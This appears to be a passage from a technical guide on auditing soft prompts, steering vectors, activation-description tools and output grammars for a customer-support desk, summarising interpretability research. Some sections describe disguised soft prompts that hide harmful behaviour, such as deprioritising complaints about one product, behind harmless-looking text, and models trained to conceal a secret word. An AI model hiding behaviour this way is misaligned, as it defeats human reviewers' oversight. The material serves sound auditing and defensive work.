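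Ordinary soft prompts usually read as nonsense when translated into their nearest tokens. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), published on a researcher's own website, describes a soft prompt that made Gemma 3 4B answer concisely. Its nearest tokens were "London" and three words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosine similarities of only about 0.09. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, add that using the nearest words as an ordinary prompt loses all of the soft prompt's benefit.

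A sensible reading can be more misleading than nonsense. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to do one task while reading as a text about something else. They chose the text in advance, started from its embeddings and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = task loss + γ × average squared distance between each vector and the embedding of its assigned word.

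A large γ keeps the vectors close to the chosen words at the expense of the task. They found that 0.01 worked well for every task. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences. The table gives averages over all the texts:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, disguised soft prompt | Overlap with the chosen text |
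|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94 per cent typically means that one word is wrong. Accuracy fell by at most about 2 per cent of its original value. The disguise worked better in larger models and with longer prompts. It worked poorly with only four vectors, where the overlap stayed below 60 per cent.

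Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this to hide a harmful prompt behind harmless words. For example, a supplier could sell the desk a soft prompt that makes the model mark every complaint about a certain product as not urgent, while its projected text reads only "answer the customer politely".

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, offer an explanation for why the words nearest to a soft prompt are usually nonsense. They found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space separate from those of natural language, with no words nearby, so comparing the two directly may mislead. The disguised prompts don't contradict this, because the penalty kept them close to real words, though those words have little to do with what the vectors do.

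### Readability and performance

Patel and colleagues require a reading of a soft prompt to be scrutable, meaning that a person can understand it, and faithful, meaning that it captures what the soft prompt does. The readings of the disguised prompts are scrutable but not faithful.

They then tried to train prompts that meet both requirements. They used RLPrompt, an existing method that searches for prompts made of real tokens, so the words and the prompt are the same thing. To encourage readable text, they added a reward for prompts that another model, GPT-2 XL, rated as probable English. The table shows the results for five-token prompts that made a small model judge film reviews:

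| What the training rewarded | Accuracy | Example of a resulting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy, with a little weight on probable text | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Probable text only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

Patel and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that readability and performance conflict. The 50 per cent accuracy is what guessing would give, as expected when nothing in the training rewards accuracy. The second prompt is also no easier to understand than the first, so the experiment measured how much performance drops when the text is made more probable, and it produced no readable prompt to compare.

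*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes a training method that may make soft prompts easier to interpret without making them less effective. A soft prompt usually comes before the user's message with nothing around it. In this method, the trained vectors fill the gap in a sentence such as "Be ___" or "You should ___", and the sentence varies during training. The researcher trained four vectors to have the same effect as the instruction "Be concise" and then asked the model what they meant. With the usual placement, its answers included "Rewrite." With the sentence frames, its first answer was "Be concise." The framed vectors also reproduced the instruction's effect slightly better, closing 99 per cent of the gap in token probabilities between the model with and without the instruction, compared with 97 per cent for the usual placement.

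The method did less well on a literary style that came from a steering vector and had no written equivalent. The framed version closed 66 per cent of the gap, compared with 76 per cent for the usual version. The model described the framed vectors as "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which fitted the style, but also as an instruction to imitate characters who don't exist. All these results come from three targets and one small model. Still, the desk could train its soft prompt both ways and keep the framed version if it is just as accurate on held-out messages.

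### Describing a soft prompt in sentences

A model can often describe a soft prompt better than its nearest words can. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method called InSPEcT that works in four steps:

1. Run the soft prompt through the model and record its activations at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists descriptions of several other tasks, followed by a row of placeholder tokens, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
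3. Run the second prompt and replace the placeholders' activations at a chosen layer with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it processes the soft prompt as a task description, it should write one in the same style as the examples.

One description of a soft prompt that sorted news articles listed World, Sports, Business and Technology, in a slightly different order. Descriptions tended to be more accurate for longer soft prompts and for those that did their task better.

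InSPEcT can also reveal shortcuts that a soft prompt has learned. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI often appear with particular answers, so a model can score well without understanding the sentences. When the researchers asked which features the soft prompts used, the descriptions contained these words more often than before training. The model also chose the associated answer too often when a description contained these words, but showed no such bias on average when it didn't. At the desk, a similar question might reveal that the soft prompt leads the model to treat the word "immediately" as proof of urgency.

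The method is awkward in practice. The model has 32 layers, so there are 1,024 ways to pair a layer to record from with a layer to insert into, and Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most pairs produce nonsense. Because searching them all took about 25 minutes per task on a powerful graphics card, the researchers trained a separate translator that reads a soft prompt and writes a description directly.

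The translator was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the soft prompts were trained for, fine-tuned with LoRA on pairs of a soft prompt and a text describing its task. One version was trained on the 5,500 sets of five related labels mentioned in the section on training, and had to write out the labels. Another was trained on 539 varied language tasks, with ten paraphrases of each task's instructions. On label sets it hadn't seen, the first version named 80 per cent of the labels. InSPEcT named none, even after a search for the best layers.

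To test whether the descriptions were more than plausible guesses, the researchers used them as written prompts on 96 new tasks and scored the outputs from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answers. The soft prompts scored about 0.7. The translator's descriptions scored 0.22, or 32 per cent of the soft prompts' score, and InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13 per cent of it. The translator had an advantage because it wrote ten descriptions per task and the researchers kept the one that did best on the training examples.

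The translator is in one respect better than the 32 per cent suggests, because even the original human-written task instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. A correct description of the task therefore also lacks most of what the translator's descriptions lack. The missing information probably includes the expected wording and format of the answers, which a soft prompt can learn from hundreds of examples.

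The more serious limitation for a reviewer is that the training pairs taught the translator to describe the task, so it can indicate what a soft prompt is for but not how it works. The target text would have been the same for a soft prompt that sorts complaints by their content and one that relies on a few telltale words. It would also have left out any hidden second behaviour, such as ignoring one product. The translator also made plain mistakes, such as describing a soft prompt for grading film reviews as one for sorting messages into invitations, retweets and information. A desk with a different base model would probably need to train a new translator.

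A reviewer who has the training data can find a description another way. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) put a trained soft prompt where the system prompt normally goes and asked the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model often answered with something generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant". So they had it write one sentence at a time in many versions, tested each version as a system prompt on the training data, and kept the four with which the model predicted the data best.

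Their data were number sequences from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B instructed to love a certain animal. The numbers looked random to a reader, but 18 of the 20 recovered texts named the right animal. When used as system prompts, the texts made the model name that animal as its favourite 88 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the original instructions and 5 per cent for the default prompt. Seven other prompt-search methods, none of which asked the model to describe a soft prompt, never found a prompt that named the animal. This case is easier than the desk's in one way, because a written instruction had produced the data and a good description was therefore certain to exist.

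All these checks are forms of what *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) calls plug-in evaluation, which means replacing the trained vectors with their description and measuring whether the behaviour stays the same. The reviewer can test any description of the desk's soft prompt this way, whoever wrote it. If the model sorts complaints nearly as well with the description as with the soft prompt, the description accounts for most of the behaviour on those messages. It could still omit something that only affects other messages, so the reviewer should look closely at the cases where the two give different results.

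### Testing the label on a steering vector

A steering vector's label comes from the examples used to build it. The desk calls its vector "formality" because it subtracted informal replies from formal ones, but a reviewer can't confirm that name from the vector's 4,096 numbers. Raj's comparison with random and shuffled vectors is one way to test such a label. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examines how much such a comparison can prove.

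They first make the comparison fair. As Raj did for one group of controls, they match the vectors by their effect on unrelated prompts instead of their length:

off-target change = average over neutral prompts of KL( p(next token | no steering) ‖ p(next token | steering) ).

They adjusted every strength until this figure was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the target behaviour. In the main test, the vector was meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They measured how far it moved the model's logits towards the correct answer on 128 questions, and compared its effect with those of three groups of 320 vectors. The real vector's average effect was 4.23.

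| Comparison vectors | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Number that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine above 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Same pairs, with positive and negative swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The vector clearly beat the first two groups. Against the third, the p-value was 1.6 per cent, above the required 1 per cent. Taken alone, the third result might suggest that the pairs had captured nothing special.

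The last column gives another explanation. All four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosines above 0.80 with it. When the pairs largely agree, shuffling the labels can't remove their common direction and often only reverses it. For example, suppose three pairs have differences of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), which average to (2, 0). If a random swap reverses the first, the three add up to (2, −2), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the real vector. Every other set of swaps gives a cosine of at least 0.71 or at most −0.71. A failure against shuffled vectors therefore doesn't prove that a label is wrong, and the desk should report each shuffled vector's cosine with the real one alongside the result.

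Comparison vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73 per cent of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91 per cent. A good score is therefore evidence for a broad group of directions more than for one exact vector. Luo and colleagues measured this after the main experiment, for only one behaviour at one layer.

The vector also had to do well on its worst questions, and it failed this requirement against all three groups. At least seven of the 128 questions moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more. The complete test is strict, but a vector for switching from English to French passed it in two models. Those results would change if the statistical assumptions behind them were slightly wrong.

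The most useful experiment in *SteerCheck* for a reviewer may be a simpler one that used two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user believes something false and one in which the user is right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vector helped the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also hurt the correct answer when the user was right. The vector was labeled as resisting false claims, but in those three cases it seems to have made the model disagree with the user in general.

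The results for written answers, which three people rated, differed from the scores. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering raised the share of answers with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without a clear loss when the user was right. In Qwen3-14B, which had the only combination to pass on scores, the gain was under 2 points and could easily be due to chance. An automatic judge was too inaccurate to settle the matter, with an agreement score of 0.56, below the 0.80 the researchers had required.

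If the desk uses a vector to stop the model from accepting false warranty claims, the reviewer should also test it on customers whose claims are true, and read the replies. A forecast of the vector's side effects can help the reviewer choose such tests. For a formality vector, the reviewer would similarly test both good news and bad news, because the formal letters in the desk's examples may have been mostly refusals.

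### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce

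average of ‖h − recovered h‖²,

so a description earns a better score if it contains more of the information in the activation. For three Claude models, the recovered activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

A reviewer could use such a tool on the desk's model with the steering vector switched on and look for words such as "formal" or "official letter". There is some evidence that this can work. When the researchers steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards believing that it was in a test, the descriptions mentioned tests more often in all six evaluations. Steering it the other way made such mentions less common. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, described the difference between the activations of two models, one of which had learned to conceal a secret word. The descriptions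 revealed the word for most of the models they tested. A steering vector is also a difference between activations, so a reviewer might be able to describe the vector itself the same way.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the idea more directly by adding steering vectors for 58 concepts to layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and checking whether the descriptions named the concept. The standard tool was trained on layer 24, but it named the concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that took activations from 28 layers at once was also more sensitive. A reviewer who looks at only one layer could therefore miss a vector that is easy to detect in another.

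The descriptions are not reliable enough to accept without checking, because the training doesn't require them to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some tools drifted into garbled text as they got better at recovering the activations, so the researchers began later runs by training on summaries written by Claude. Rewording the finished descriptions or translating them into French made recovery only slightly worse, which suggests that they didn't carry information in a hidden code.

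False claims remained common. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. The researchers found three patterns that help in judging a claim:

- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details.
- Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
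- Removing a true claim from a description usually made recovery worse than removing a false one, but this was too erratic to settle individual cases.

They could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. The patterns may not hold for claims about what the model is "thinking", which can't be checked the same way.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pass the method's basic test, by containing enough information to pick out an activation, and still explain the activation wrongly. Suppose every formal letter in the training text were also a legal notice. The label "legal notice" would then be enough to recover the activation for formality, but it would be wrong for the desk's replies. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, by whether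 it is true of the activation, instead of giving the whole description one score.

More training doesn't solve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate grew in three other families of models and proposes a training signal that limits the growth. Bazzani and Mossing cut false claims substantially with a short final phase in which a judge model rewarded true ones. But the descriptions then named fewer of the added concepts, so a tool that makes fewer mistakes about the text may be worse at detecting a steering vector.

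These tools are therefore best for finding hypotheses to test. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions indicated that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it switched language. That led the researchers to look for faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and finding them confirmed the cause. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens.

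### What a grammar proves and what it hides

A reviewer can list all ten records that the desk's grammar permits and confirm that each one is acceptable. When a format allows too many strings to list, software can still prove some statements about all of them. For example, to check that every record has a category, the software builds a second finite-state machine that accepts only records without one, then searches for a string that both machines accept. If there is none, the grammar cannot produce a record without a category. The same method works for context-free grammars as long as a finite-state machine can recognize the fault.

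This proof covers the rules, but the engine may still apply them incorrectly. It also covers only part of what the model writes. Anthropic says the grammar in its service applies to the final response but not to the model's thinking, so the thinking may not follow the schema.

Masking also removes evidence. In the earlier example, "billing" went into the record although the model gave "refund" the highest probability. If the next customer does have a billing problem and the model gives "billing" 95 per cent, the record will be identical, so a reviewer can't tell from the records that the first case was missing a category.

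If the desk runs its own engine, it can preserve the difference by logging two things before the mask applies: the total probability of the permitted tokens and the most likely forbidden token. For the two customers, the log might look like this:

| Record | Probability of permitted tokens | Most likely forbidden token |
|---|---|---|
| billing | 50% | refund |
| billing | 98% | invoice |

If "refund" appears in hundreds of entries, the desk probably needs a new category. A low percentage doesn't always mean this, because the most likely token may have been "Billing" with a capital letter or the start of a greeting. The reviewer therefore has to check the forbidden tokens as well as the percentages.

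A desk that uses a provider's schema option may not have access to these numbers. It can instead resend a sample of messages without the schema and see which categories the model writes freely. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's service adds a system prompt only when there is a schema. The desk can make the two runs more comparable by describing the format in its own prompt in both. The system prompt that Anthropic adds counts towards the input tokens, so comparing the token counts with and without the schema roughly shows its length, but not its wording.

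The service also puts required fields before optional ones, whatever order the schema lists them in. Suppose the desk adds an optional field for a short explanation and places it before the category, so that the model explains its choice first. The service moves the explanation to the end, so the model chooses the category before explaining it. A reviewer who relied on the schema alone would get the order wrong. Making the explanation a required field prevents this.

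### Records that allow someone to repeat the check

Luo and colleagues decided to measure the cosines of their comparison vectors only after the main experiment was over. They had kept the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, so they could rebuild all 960 vectors exactly. They had also set their criteria for success before seeing the results, and they kept failed and abandoned runs instead of replacing them. If the desk has saved only the winning vector and its score, a reviewer can't go back and investigate new questions about the experiment.

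They also stored a hash of each vector. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. If the desk's server logs the hash of each control it loads, the reviewer can confirm that the archived file is the one that was in use. Camargo's proof implies that the reviewer may not be able to tell from the replies alone which control produced them.

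| Control | Files to keep | Settings to record | Results to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The complete text the model receives, in order | Which parts are in the system prompt, and any option that makes the provider add text | Scores for every wording tried, and for the winner on held-out messages |
| Soft prompt | The vectors, their starting values and the training examples | Exact model weights, position in the input, learning rate and random seed | Held-out accuracy, plus any description in words and how well it works as a prompt |
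| Steering vector | The vector and the contrastive pairs | Exact model weights, layer, strength, token positions and the seed for comparison vectors | Scores for each message with and without the vector, side effects, and results for the comparison vectors |
| Grammar | The schema or rule file, with examples of valid and invalid records | Engine version, tokeniser and token limit | Probability of permitted tokens, most likely forbidden token and reason for stopping |

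For all four, the desk should also record the model version, the sampling settings, the test messages and the judge's name and instructions. For each live request, it then needs to record only the hashes, the model version and the time, because the rest is in the archive.

The reviewer can test the archive by loading the controls on a separate server, running the stored test messages and comparing the scores with the recorded ones. The replies probably won't match word for word. Sampling makes them vary, and small differences in how hardware rounds numbers can change a close choice between tokens, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw in their odd-number test. Rates are a better comparison. If the desk recorded 90 per cent formal replies on 200 messages, a faithful repeat with new replies should usually give a rate within about 6 percentage points of that.

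The reviewer should then run the same messages with each control switched off in turn. If switching one off makes no difference, either the control has no effect on those messages or the server never applied it. The logged hashes can help the reviewer tell which.
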